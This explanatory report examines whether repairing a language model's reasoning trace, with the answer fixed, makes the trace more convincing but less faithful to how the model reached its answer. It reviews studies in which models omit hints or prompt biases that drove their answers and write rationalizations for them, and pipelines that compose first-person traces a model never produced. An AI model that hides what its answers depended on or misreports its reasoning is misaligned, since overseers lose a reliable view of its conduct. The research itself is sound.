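# Does Repairing a Model's Reasoning Trace Make It More Convincing but Less Faithful?

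## What a repaired reasoning trace is and what is in dispute

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. When given a problem, it often writes out its working before answering. This working is called its reasoning trace, or chain of thought. Developers encourage it because it tends to make answers to hard problems more accurate, and because people can read the trace in the hope of seeing where the answer came from.

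Reasoning traces often contain wrong steps even when the final answer is right. In *GRACE*, Pham, Le and Luu (2026) had people check traces step by step against the documents the models were reasoning from. Of the traces with at least one bad step, 49.5% still ended in the correct answer. The team had picked traces on which automatic judges disagreed, so this figure does not estimate the rate in everyday use. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) reports that, across many leading models, between 8.2% and 44.1% of credited answers came from guessing, enumeration or another invalid shortcut.

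Repairing a trace like this means correcting the wrong step so that the reasoning supports the answer, which was already right. The repaired trace is a better argument for the answer than the original, but it may also be a false and more convincing account of how the model reached it.

### How a model writes a trace

A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words; some models split numbers into single digits. To produce each token, the model runs all the text so far, including the question, through many layers of arithmetic, which give a probability for every possible next token. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The model produces its answer the same way it produces its written reasoning, with the question still in the input.

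The model can therefore use the trace like scrap paper, writing down a number in one step and using it in the next. But most of the calculation happens between one token and the next, in long lists of numbers inside the network called activations, and only the chosen token appears in the text. Nothing in the procedure ensures that the text records this calculation.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives a small example of the gap between a model's explanation and its computation. Researchers found that the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 using parallel paths, one that estimates the sum and another that calculates its last digit exactly. When asked how it got 95, the model described carrying the 1, as taught in school. The researchers suggest that it learned to explain sums from explanations people had written, but had to learn to do sums some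 other way. The model explained its method after answering, whereas a reasoning trace comes before the answer and so could affect it. The text alone is not enough to tell whether it does in a given case, because that depends on the model's computation.

### Plausible, faithful, sound

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) criticized researchers for conflating an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing people find it, with its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects "the true reasoning process of the model". The terms were older, but this paper made the case for keeping them separate. Its example is a separate component that learns from human-written explanations to produce text justifying another model's decisions. Even if the text convinces everybody, it may have nothing to do with the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that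 the worst case may be a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the plausible but unfaithful explanation attached to it for the model's reasoning.

Two of their other claims are directly relevant to repair. They argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. They also argue that faithfulness is a matter of degree, because any explanation simplifies and so loses something.

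Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, apply the contrast to language models that explain themselves. They argue that training favours plausibility because models learn from text that people wrote and then from ratings that people gave, both of which reward whatever reads well to a person. Training puts no comparable pressure on models to report their computation accurately. To make the idea of a "true reasoning process" easier to test, this report narrows it and treats an explanation as faithful to the extent that it accurately reports what the model's answer depended on.

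A third virtue of an explanation is soundness, which means that every step is true and follows from what came before. A careful reader could check this without knowing that a model was involved.

An explanation can be plausible, faithful or sound without being either of the other two. Agarwal and colleagues imagine a model that predicts a patient's risk of epilepsy and cites the white blood cell count and serotonin level, when the prediction really rests on something like the weekday of the appointment. A doctor would find this explanation plausible, but it is unfaithful, and it is also unsound if the blood values do not support the prediction. If the same model instead reported that the risk is high because the appointment fell on a Tuesday, the explanation would be faithful, but no doctor would accept it and the conclusion would not follow. A correct derivation of 5! = 120 from the axioms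 of arithmetic, written out in a few thousand lines of formal logic, is sound. Hardly any student would finish it or be persuaded by it, and it would be unfaithful if the model giving it had simply memorised the answer.

The 5! example also comes from Agarwal and colleagues, who point out, surely rightly, that a student is better served by 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 than by the truth about how the model found the number. But if the model recalled 120 from memory, and someone offers that line as an account of how it got the answer, the line is a rationalization, because it gives reasons that the answer did not depend on. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) similarly defines post-hoc reasoning as steps "retroactively constructed to rationalize a predetermined answer". A rationalization in this sense can be a sound argument, as the multiplication is, even though the word suggests a bad one in ordinary speech.

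Researchers use these words inconsistently. *GRACE*, for instance, calls a step "faithful" if the source documents support it, which is closer to soundness. Pham and colleagues call this context faithfulness and distinguish it from faithfulness to the model's own process. They point out that a step can have either without the other.

### Prompt, trace and answer

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, offer a compact way of drawing the distinction. Call the prompt P, the trace C and the answer A. In a faithful case, influence runs from the prompt through the trace to the answer:

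P → C → A

In an unfaithful case, there is also a direct route, P → A, which bypasses the trace. The trace may look fine and even match the answer, but it leaves out some of what produced the answer.

They derive three requirements from this picture. A trace is sufficient if reading it leaves little uncertainty about the answer, so that H(A | C) is low. It is complete if the prompt adds almost no information about the answer given the trace, so that I(P; A | C) is close to zero. It is necessary if the answer causally depends on it, so that changing the trace changes the answer. Necessity separates reasoning from rationalization, and establishing it requires altering the trace and seeing what happens to the answer, because reading the trace is not enough.

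A repair replaces C with a corrected trace, C\*, after A already exists. C\* therefore cannot be necessary for A, because it had not been written when A was produced. The answer is more likely to have influenced C\*, since whoever makes the repair can see the answer and picks corrections that lead to it. A repair can improve sufficiency by letting a reader work out A from the steps in C\*. C\* might also correctly describe something that A did depend on. That relation is weaker than the arrow from C to A, and much of the dispute is about whether it ever holds and how anyone would know.

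### Twelve boxes of pencils

Suppose a model is asked how many unbroken pencils are in 12 boxes of 8 if 15 are broken. Its trace reads "12 × 8 = 86, 86 − 15 = 81", and its answer is 81.

The trace "12 × 8 = 86, 86 − 15 = 81" reaches the right answer through two errors that cancel. The product of 12 and 8 is 96, not 86, and 86 − 15 is 71, not 81. Changing 86 to 96 in both places corrects both errors and gives "12 × 8 = 96, 96 − 15 = 81", which is sound and anyone would accept.

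This is a silent recovery, meaning that the model reached the right answer after a written error without mentioning the error. *RFEval* (2026), a test of how models handle altered reasoning, calls it a silent correction. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) finds that written errors rarely affect the final answers of reasoning models. The most common reasons it gives are that the model tried a different strategy (40%) or explicitly checked and corrected itself (33.3%), both of which a reader can see in the trace. The pencil trace shows neither, only a calculation that starts with 86 and gives the result for 96.

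At least three histories could lie behind it.

The model may have computed 96 and miswritten it. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (Sun, Stolfo and Sachan, 2025) gives some reason to take this possibility seriously. The researchers trained probes, which are small classifiers that read a quantity off a model's activations, on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, as it added three-digit numbers. Just before the model wrote its result, the probes could recover the first digit of the correct sum more than 90% of the time, on a set of problems about half of which the model got wrong. Inside the written steps of word problems, the figure was between 80% and 90%. The numbers to be added were readable in an early layer, but the correct sum became readable only much deeper in the network, which is evidence that the probes were not doing the addition themselves. The researchers still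 think the probes were probably sharpening partial and noisy information about the result rather than reading a finished answer. Their experiments covered addition and subtraction, not multiplications such as 12 × 8. Finding a correct number in the activations also doesn't show that a later step used it.

Alternatively, the model may have had the answer 81 before it wrote anything. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, probed five small models at the last token before the trace, on four kinds of question with two possible answers. On most tasks the probe predicted the final answer with a score above 0.9, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Pushing the activations in the direction the probe had found often flipped the answer, and the models then wrote reasoning to support the new one. In one trace, the model wrote that Lionel Messi was a basketball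 player. The probes did worse on logical deduction, at 0.69 to 0.88, which was also the task where written reasoning improved accuracy most. Models therefore seem more likely to have an answer before the trace when they can answer the question without written reasoning. The pencil problem may well be easy enough for that, though the study did not include arithmetic.

Or the prompt may have contained a hint, such as a remark that a colleague had got 81, and the model took its answer from that. The Anthropic researchers gave Claude a hard cosine to calculate, along with a suggested answer, and found that it worked backwards from the suggestion to an intermediate step that would lead to it. Models differ in how often they acknowledge a hint's influence. Jia and colleagues looked at science questions where adding a hint had changed the answer. Qwen3-8B's traces acknowledged the hint's influence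 in 89.4% of cases, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B's did so in 54.3%.

The same repair is accurate in one of these histories and misleading in the other two. If the model computed 96 and miswrote it, the repaired trace contains the number that the answer depended on, which the original did not. If the model already had the answer, or took it from the hint, the repair adds a product that played no part in the answer. It also removes the mismatch between 71 and 81, which was the only visible sign that the answer did not follow from the written working.

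The miswritten product does not fit neatly into the P, C, A scheme. The value 96 influenced the answer without passing through the written text, so by the strict test the model bypassed the original trace in this history as well. Here, however, the direct route carried the same multiplication that the repaired trace describes. The histories can also mix. Anthropic found parallel paths even in a two-digit sum, and a model might start with a fair guess at 81 that its later computation strengthens. For mixed cases, it helps to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, as Jacovi and Goldberg recommend.

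### Edit and recompute, and training on repairs

Two other practices look like repair and raise different questions.

One way to repair a trace, called edit and recompute, is to correct a step and let the model continue from there, so the answer may change. In *Co-FactChecker* (2026), a claim-checking system, an expert can delete or overwrite part of the trace, and the model continues reasoning from the altered text. *Deep Interaction* (2026) lets users edit the trace, marks their changes with asterisks so that the model gives them more weight, and removes most of what followed the edit in case the error had spread. Sun and colleagues tried to automate the correction by prompting the model to redo steps that a probe flagged as wrong, which fixed at most 11.8% of the flagged errors.

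In the pencil example, edit and recompute means changing 86 to 96, deleting everything after it and letting the model continue from there. If the model answers 81 again, 96 was in the trace before that answer was generated. The model might still have ignored the 96, but the new trace could be necessary for the new answer. A repaired trace can't be necessary for the old answer, because it was written afterwards. However, the new trace is an account of the second run and doesn't establish what happened in the first.

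The other practice is to train a model on repaired traces. *MiraMind* (2025), which deals with mental-health questions, rewrites traces full of false starts into a single orderly line of reasoning, requires the conclusion to match the stated answer, and uses the result to train smaller models. *LogicTrack* (2026) leaves its traces less tidy. It takes traces with correct answers, has formal checkers verify the steps, and trains models on about 6,000 examples, partly so that they learn to signal a wrong step and go back. The rewriting in *MiraMind* is very close to a repair. But when a trace is used for training, the question is how the trained model will reason, and a trace can be useful for that even if it poorly reflects the run it came from.

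Some methods combine the two practices. In *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits*, Yakovleva, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) find the first place where a trace breaks an instruction about how to reason, such as to reason in Chinese. They replace a token or two, let the model continue, and later train it on only the replaced tokens. In one version, compliance rose from 13% to 97%, while accuracy on the underlying problems barely changed. The method never holds an answer fixed while cleaning up the steps behind it.

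Knowing the correct answer helps less with repair in the strict sense than one might expect. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?*, gave four models the correct answers to problems and asked them to find the faulty steps in written solutions. In 11 of 12 comparisons, having the answers brought no statistically significant improvement. The team's own remedy is to sample five traces and build a new one from the steps that recur. This may well produce better reasoning, but the new trace is not a record of any of the five runs.

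### Three views and four questions

On one view, an explanation is an argument, and people should judge it by its soundness. The three histories are then irrelevant, because the repaired pencil trace is correct whoever wrote it, and a reader who wants to know how many pencils are left needs nothing more.

Others hold that a repair that keeps the answer fixed is a rationalization. The repairer starts from 81 and looks for steps that end there, which makes the explanation worthless as evidence about the model. Someone deciding whether to trust the model with the next problem would learn more from the flawed trace. People who hold this view and people who hold the soundness view could agree on every fact about the pencils and still disagree, because they want the explanation for different purposes.

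A third view is that a repair can make an explanation match the model's computation more closely. For example, if the model miswrites a number it has computed, correcting that number makes the trace a more accurate report. The disagreement with the rationalization view is at least partly factual, because it depends on how often such cases occur and whether anyone can identify them.

Four questions divide these views, and each has its own family of tests.

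An early-answering test checks whether the written steps produced the answer. An experimenter cuts the trace short and makes the model answer at once. If the model answers 81 before writing any product, it did not need the written product.

To test whether a model's answer depends on a step in its reasoning trace, an experimenter inserts a mistake or a correction at that step and has the model continue from the altered text. If the answer changes accordingly, it depended on the step. If the answer stays the same, either it did not depend on the step or the model recovered from the edit without saying so.

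A counterfactual test checks whether the explanation predicts the model's other answers. It changes the question, say to 13 boxes, or removes the hint, then checks whether the new answer fits the earlier explanation. Simulatability measures how well an observer who has read the explanation can predict such answers.

To study whether readers find a repaired trace more convincing, and whether they can tell when it misleads them, researchers show people explanations of differing quality and record how much they believe them and what they do as a result. These studies measure plausibility, so one of the other tests is also needed to establish what the answer depended on and therefore whether readers are being misled.

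## The view that an explanation should be judged by its soundness

Mathematicians accept a proof if each step follows, even if its author began with a lucky guess. In 1938 the philosopher Hans Reichenbach distinguished the context of discovery, which is how someone comes to a result, from the context of justification, which is what supports it. On the soundness view, a repaired trace belongs to justification, and the objection that the model didn't reach its answer that way is about discovery.

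The pencil problem shows why this view is appealing. Anyone can check "12 × 8 = 96, 96 − 15 = 81" in a few seconds, and after that they no longer depend on the model. They can't use the original trace to check the answer. A student who learned from it would think that 12 × 8 is 86, and a teacher would rightly mark it down.

Soundness also limits what a repairer can do. True premises and valid steps never lead to a false conclusion, so if the model had wrongly answered 80, no sound derivation could reach that answer. A repairer who insists on soundness starts from the answer but can't justify a false one, so a failed repair is a reason to doubt the answer.

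Ling and colleagues point out that a wrong step in a trace with a correct answer can also spread, because developers train small models on traces that larger models wrote and use such traces to annotate benchmarks. A filter that keeps every trace with a correct answer would keep the original pencil trace.

Researchers were editing machine explanations for readers before reasoning traces became common. A method in Atanasova (2022), *Accountable and Explainable Methods for Complex Reasoning over Text*, reorders, inserts, deletes and paraphrases text in fact-checking explanations to make them fluent. Fluency is a much weaker aim than soundness, which requires a way to check the argument itself.

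### Refining explanations with a theorem prover

The most rigorous check comes from Quan, Valentino and colleagues (2024), in *Verification and Refinement of Natural Language Explanations through LLM-Symbolic Theorem Proving*. They work on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a hypothesis follows from a premise. In one of their examples, the premise says that a woman is playing the violin, and the hypothesis says that she is playing an instrument. The explanation is the fact that connects them: a violin is an instrument. An explanation E is logically valid if the premise p and the explanation together entail the hypothesis h:

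p ∪ E ⊨ h

A language model translates all three into formal logic, so that the explanation becomes ∀x (Violin(x) → Instrument(x)). Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks formal proofs, reports syntax errors for the model to fix. The model then drafts a proof, and Isabelle tests it. If a step fails, the model uses that step and the error message to rewrite the explanation. It also drops facts that the proof doesn't need. The loop runs for up to ten rounds.

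With GPT-4, the share of valid explanations rose from 36% to 84% on e-SNLI, where each explanation is a single sentence. It rose from 12% to 55% on QASC, where explanations typically have two sentences, and from 2% to 37% on WorldTree, where they have up to sixteen. Some of the original explanations failed because they were translated into logic incorrectly, so the low starting rates make the originals look worse than they were.

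The answer is fixed here. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers merge the question and the correct option into the hypothesis, and the loop can change only the explanation. But the answer came from the dataset and people wrote the original explanations, so there is no model reasoning for the refined version to misreport. The results therefore show that this kind of repair can improve an argument, but they don't show how it affects an account of a model's reasoning.

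Validity is also weaker than soundness. Isabelle checks whether the hypothesis follows from the stated facts, but it cannot check whether those facts are true. A model that can rewrite the facts but not the conclusion can therefore always pass by adding a false fact or restating the conclusion. Quan and colleagues had people read the refined explanations and found that the model seldom did either. On QASC, 1.82% of GPT-4's explanations contained a false statement, such as one defining all tetrapods as having four limbs, which is false of snakes. The readers found no false statements in the other two datasets. A few explanations, mostly on WorldTree, only repeated the premise and hypothesis.

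A follow-up paper, *Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations* (Quan, Valentino and colleagues, 2025), reached validity rates of 95%, 90% and 73% on the same three datasets with the model DeepSeek-V3. It added a test for contradictory facts, from which anything can be proved, and a step in which a model looks for wrong quantifiers, such as the "all" in "all animals are mammals". Removing the quantifier step barely changed the validity rate on e-SNLI, from 95% to 96%, but the researchers found more quantifier errors when they checked the translations by hand. Isabelle can therefore certify a proof about sentences that differ slightly from the ones a reader sees, and the validity rate doesn't measure that difference.

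### CRAFT: one trace from five

Most traces don't translate neatly into logic. CRAFT, Ling and colleagues' method for building one trace from five, uses agreement between traces instead of a prover. The theory is that correct steps recur across attempts while errors vary.

A program first finds the terms that many steps in the five traces share, then removes steps whose overlap with those terms is more than one standard deviation below the average. A language model turns each remaining trace into a graph, with steps as nodes and logical relations as links. The program merges the five graphs, drops links with too little support, and orders the remaining steps so that each comes after the steps it relies on. The model then writes a new trace by following that order one step at a time.

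CRAFT takes its answer from the new trace instead of keeping the original one, and accuracy changes a great deal. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition mathematics problems, GPT-5.4-nano got 44.1% right with ordinary written reasoning and 63.2% with CRAFT. CRAFT was more accurate than all twelve alternatives in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset. CRAFT is therefore a way to solve problems better, and we can learn little from this result about what happens when someone repairs the steps but keeps the answer.

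Much of the gain may come from solving the problem again along an orderly plan, rather than from agreement between traces. In a separate run on OlympiadBench, CRAFT scored 60.6% with five traces and 58.1% with only one, when no other trace could confirm a step. Ling and colleagues also acknowledge that agreement does not guarantee correctness, and that a rationalization common to many traces could survive the process. For instance, if a hint in the prompt led all five attempts to the same answer, they might well contain the same invented reasons.

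### Does knowing the answer help?

Before building CRAFT, Ling and colleagues ran a pilot in which giving four models the correct answer hardly helped them spot faulty steps. They reasoned that if bad steps come from uncertainty about the answer, supplying the answer should fix them.

That half of the pilot used PRMBench, a set of written solutions with planted errors, with 200 problems for each of three types of error: redundant steps, logically invalid steps, and problems with missing or misleading conditions. The only significant difference was on redundant steps, where DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score rose by just 0.02. This is discouraging because a repairer has to find a bad step before correcting it, though this half of the pilot tested models on other people's solutions and not on their own traces.

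In the other half, the models wrote their own reasoning for 125 problems from each of four datasets, and the researchers scored it with *ROSCOE* (2022), a set of automatic measures of reasoning quality. On CosmosQA, a reading-comprehension dataset, giving the models the answer raised the pooled score for all four, but only by 0.004 to 0.009 on a scale from 0 to 1. Ling and colleagues attribute this mostly to copying. ROSCOE compares the trace with text that includes the correct option, so a model that repeats the option scores higher. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, all four models' scores fell slightly.

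One of the ROSCOE measures has the name "faithfulness", which invites a misunderstanding. For a trace with N steps h₁ to h_N and a source text s, it is

(1/N) Σ r-align(hᵢ → s)

where r-align measures how closely a step matches the source text. The average is meant to catch steps that misread the problem, wander off it or stay too vague. It compares two texts and takes no account of the model's computation, so a trace that a person wrote would get the same score as an identical one from a model. It isn't a test of soundness either. Changing 86 to 96 in the pencil trace would probably hardly move the score, because neither number appears in the problem.

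CRAFT's traces scored higher on this measure than ordinary ones in all eight settings. This is some evidence that they stick more closely to the problem, but not that they show what the answer depended on. *FaithRL* (2026), like *GRACE*, uses "faithfulness" to mean support from the supplied evidence.

### RECAST: writing a trace for a finished answer

*RECAST* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) goes further than repair by having another model write the reasoning trace. The team wants traces for training smaller models, but some companies hide a model's reasoning and show users only its final answer, which leaves no original trace to correct. In one trial, Claude-Sonnet-5.5 used 9,949 tokens and returned just an answer.

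This second model, the decoder, receives the question and the target model's complete answer. It writes a solution in the first person, from understanding the problem to verifying the result. The solution must be at least about as long as the answer it explains. A third model then cleans the text by removing dialogue, remarks about the task and early announcements of the final answer, but it may not add new mathematics. The program keeps the raw version and uses it, with a note, if the cleaning fails.

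In this pipeline, the answer is fixed before the trace exists. When a dataset supplies a reference answer, the pipeline ends the trace with that answer and discards traces that disagree with it. This removes some wrong answers but doesn't test the steps. Keeping the raw trace is good practice, but the decoder produced that too, so comparing it with the cleaned trace shows what the cleaner changed, not how Claude reached its answer.

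Wang and colleagues instruct the decoder to describe which approaches "I" considered and why "I" abandoned some of them, although it has no access to this information. A sound derivation needs no such history, and a defender of the soundness view has no reason to want one. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the result is a proxy that may contain post-hoc rationalization, and by "auditable" they mean only that the trace is structured, self-contained and free of certain artifacts. They also have not shown that training on these traces produces better models. Their reported check of the full pipeline used one mathematics problem, to confirm that the parts worked together.

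### Training on traces that make no sense

The training argument for repair assumes that bad traces make worse models. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) tested how far that is true. They used iGSM, a collection of computer-generated word problems with a complete record of which quantities depend on which, so a program can check every step of a trace. They trained small models of 124 million parameters on problems needing up to 15 operations, then tested them on problems needing up to 23.

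Some models learned from correct traces. Others learned from traces swapped in from unrelated problems, or from traces whose opening sentences the researchers had scrambled into a meaningless block. One model learned to give the answer without a trace. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
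| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| None | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |
| Swapped between problems | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |

The models trained on swapped traces answered about 82% of problems in the training range correctly, but never wrote a valid trace. The model with no trace did better, at 87.6%, so the swapped traces seem to have contributed nothing, and the 82% doesn't prove that the content of a trace is irrelevant. That average is high because it includes many short problems. At 20 operations and beyond, the models trained on swapped traces did little better than a program that always answers zero, which would get about 15%.

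The soundness view is right that traces full of irrelevant steps make poor training data, but the scrambled traces are evidence against the stronger claim that a trace must be sound to be useful for training. With 10% of the sentences scrambled, no trace passed the checker, yet the model trained on these traces was as accurate as the one trained on correct traces, even on the harder problems. A developer who repairs every flaw in the training traces may therefore be doing unnecessary work.

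Puduppully and colleagues caution that a model may have done useful reasoning internally even if its trace is invalid. They did not measure whether any trace accurately reported the computation behind its answer, and they warn against extrapolating directly from such small models to the most capable ones.

### When readers cannot check the steps

The case for judging an explanation by its soundness is strongest when readers can check the reasoning themselves, as they can with arithmetic, formal proofs, and short arguments from a document they have at hand.

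But soundness is hard to check. In one iGSM problem, a correct step adds Q and w, where Q is 21. Another quantity, A, is also 21, so a trace that adds A and w gets the right total with correct arithmetic but uses the wrong quantity. Puduppully and colleagues' program catches this because it has a record of what each step should depend on. Even the model trained only on correct traces made such mistakes on the hardest problems, where 31.6% of its correct answers had invalid traces. About half of those invalid traces passed every check of form and arithmetic and failed only when the program compared them with the problem's structure. Ordinary questions about medicine or law don't come with that structure written down.

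A reader who can't check a trace has to treat its apparent quality as a clue to whether the answer is right. Ye and Durrett found that explanations people judge to be good often accompany more accurate answers, but that finding applies to explanations as the models wrote them. If someone cleans up every trace and leaves every answer alone, the traces behind wrong answers may look as good as the rest, and quality will no longer help readers tell which answers are right. A strict repairer would refuse to polish the trace behind a wrong answer, but a repairer who can't check the steps either wouldn't know when to refuse. Studies of readers are needed to find out whether they then trust the result more.

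The view is weakest when someone wants to predict or audit the model. In the iGSM experiments, the model trained on correct traces correctly answered 98.8% of problems with 15 operations, 83.3% with 20 and 58.0% with 23. The share of its correct answers that had invalid traces rose from 0.5% to 7.5% to 31.6%. An auditor who saw only the correct answers could still have noticed from the traces that the model was becoming less reliable as the number of operations grew. Repairing the traces would have hidden this evidence without changing the model.

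Defenders of soundness can reply that both versions should be kept, with the repaired trace serving as an argument for the answer and the original going to whoever is auditing the model. This seems right, and it takes little extra work. But the repaired trace needs a clear label, because presenting it in the first person as the model's reasoning implies that the model reached its answer that way, and the trace's soundness is not evidence of that. Some researchers try to rewrite explanations to match the model's computation more closely, but that is a different aim and needs different evidence.

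### Letting the answer change

Edit-and-recompute methods also aim to improve the steps, but they let the answer change. An early example is *Verify-and-Edit* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2023), which samples five traces from GPT-3 and leaves the result alone if a majority reach the same answer. Otherwise, it edits the most consistent trace sentence by sentence. The model writes a question to check each sentence, a search system retrieves relevant text, and the model uses that text to write a replacement. In one example, the model wrote that the footballer John Nyskohus played for Odd Greenland, but the search turned up Adelaide City. The model then answers the original question again from the edited trace. On 2WikiMultihop, a set of questions that require combining several facts, this method answered 33.6% correctly, compared with 27.7% for taking the most common answer from the samples.

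The method edits only when the model seems unsure, so it can miss errors that the model makes consistently. *Knowledge Editing through Chain-of-Thought* (2024) tested the same trigger on questions where the model's knowledge was out of date. The trigger prompted an edit in only 37% of cases, compared with 95% for the paper's own method.

Jiao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Doctor-RAG*, work with systems that alternate between reasoning and searching for documents. A diagnosis model reads a failed attempt, identifies the type of error and finds where the attempt first went wrong. Doctor-RAG keeps everything before that point and usually regenerates the rest, with new searches if evidence was missing. If only the format of the answer is wrong, it rewrites the answer and keeps the reasoning, which is the reverse of what this report calls a repair.

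Jiao and colleagues call all of this repair, but they measure success by whether the answer changes from wrong to right. Repair corrected 12.4% to 22.5% of failed attempts, depending on the model and the search system, in each case a higher rate than starting again. Finding the right error mattered, since repair succeeded 22.1% of the time when the diagnosis agreed with a stronger model's and 10.5% when it didn't.

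Neither method would necessarily change the pencil trace. *Verify-and-Edit* would leave it unchanged if most of the samples agreed on 81, and *Doctor-RAG* works only on answers already known to be wrong. Both use the answer to decide whether the steps need attention, so they can miss a wrong step in a trace with a right answer. Catching that step requires checking the steps themselves. If the model then continues from the corrected step, its new answer may be worse than the old one, a risk that a repair avoids.

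## The view that a repair with the answer fixed is a rationalization

A repairer can avoid making the answer worse by keeping it fixed, but critics object to this constraint. They argue that the repaired trace may be a good argument for the answer, but readers can't learn anything from it about how the model reached that answer.

### The argument in premises

Setting the objection out in steps makes it easier to find where it could fail.

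1. The model produced its answer before anyone wrote the new steps.
2. An answer cannot depend on text that did not yet exist, so this answer did not depend on the new steps.
3. An explanation is faithful only to the extent that it accurately reports what the answer depended on.
4. The new steps can therefore be faithful only if they happen to match computation that the model carried out but did not write down.
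5. The editor has no evidence of such a match.
6. So nobody has grounds for presenting the new steps as an account of how the model reached its answer.

The first two premises are true of any repair, but they cover only the text of the new steps. The answer 81 could still have depended on the model computing 96, which is consistent with premise 4. So the first two premises don't show that every repair is unfaithful.

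Premise 3 is a definition, and some researchers use a different one. *SymDiag* (2026), a method that diagnoses faulty steps with symbolic logic and then repairs them, labels a trace faithful if the answer is correct and the steps have no verifiable defect. By that definition, successfully repairing a trace with a correct answer makes it faithful. The argument depends on the definition in premise 3, and *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) uses much the same definition as that premise.

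Premise 4 applies only to the new steps. If an editor corrects one step out of forty, the other thirty-nine came before the answer and may have contributed to it. But a reader who receives only the corrected version can't tell which step is new.

The conclusion is also weaker than the view's name suggests. Calling the new steps a rationalization requires evidence that they don't match the process that produced the answer, not just a lack of evidence that they do. Critics therefore need to show that convincing steps often fail to match that process, and most of their evidence is about this.

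### Writing towards a known answer

Researchers produce examples of post-hoc reasoning much as a repairer would, by starting from a fixed answer. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) gave models the correct answer and told them to "Provide a clear, convincing step-by-step reasoning that leads to this answer." The same instruction could be used with a wrong answer, so critics infer that an editor told to keep the answer would supply equally good steps for a wrong one.

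"Equally good" is an overstatement, because no sound derivation ends in a false conclusion. When Cox and colleagues pushed models' activations towards wrong answers, they found two characteristic failures in the traces. In confabulation, the model invented a false premise that supported the wrong answer. In non-entailment, it stated true premises but drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them. A reader who can check the steps would catch both failures, so the critics' point holds only where the editor and the reader can't check them.

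Could an editor simply ignore the answer while writing? Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, tested something close to this. They had a model write traces for questions that already had answers, a common way to make training data, and measured how strongly the visible answer steered the writing. Their measure uses entropy, H, which is high when the model is unsure of the next token and low when it is confident. For a question Q, an answer A and a trace R, the score, called trajectory anchoring, is

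(1/|R|) Σₜ [H(next token | Q, R up to t) − H(next token | Q, A, R up to t)]

This is the average drop in uncertainty per token when the model can see the answer.

Telling the model not to reveal the answer until the end reduced the number of distinctive words that the trace shared with the answer, but it increased trajectory anchoring, which measures how much more predictable the answer makes the trace. Peng and colleagues suggest that the model has to keep track of the answer to avoid it, much as people struggle not to think of something, but the higher score doesn't establish that mechanism. In their own method, the model first writes an outline without values, with entries such as "calculate the ratio", and then writes the trace from it. This lowered trajectory anchoring and their two other measures of the answer's influence.

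The answers in this experiment came from a different model, so the traces had no original reasoning to misreport. Even a genuine derivation is easier to predict when its answer is known, so a positive score does not prove rationalization. Still, the result suggests that adding an instruction may not make a repair independent of the answer.

### Biased prompts and hints

The classic evidence that models argue for answers they reached some other way comes from a 2023 paper by Turpin and colleagues, *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They put the correct option in the same position, such as B, in every worked example in the prompt. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, by Barez, Wu and colleagues, reports that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose the option in that position on new questions, and accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks. The models' explanations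 never mentioned the pattern. When it led them to a wrong answer, they wrote detailed reasoning to support that answer.

People also rationalize their choices. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who chose between four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none of them gave its position as a reason. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people explaining their own behaviour often work out a plausible cause, as an onlooker would. Someone who edits a model's trace is actually an onlooker. Barez and colleagues draw the general parallel between people and models, but say they aren't claiming that models think like humans.

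In the later paper *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues added six kinds of explicit hint to multiple-choice questions and looked at the cases where the hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the design with 12 open-weight reasoning models. Each model answered 498 questions, once without a hint and once with each of six hints pointing to the same wrong option. In 10,276 cases the model switched to the hinted option. An automatic judge found that the trace acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Models disclosed 79.4% of hints presented as coming from unauthorized access to the answer key, but only 35.5% of hints about the model's supposed earlier answer.

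DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here, nearly double its score in the earlier study. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a looser standard for what counts as acknowledgment. A second automatic method gave 82.6% overall, compared with 69.7% from the first, and Young did not check either against human labels, so the exact levels are uncertain. The test also did not cover the leading closed models. But even the best of the 12 models tested left out the hint in about one case in ten.

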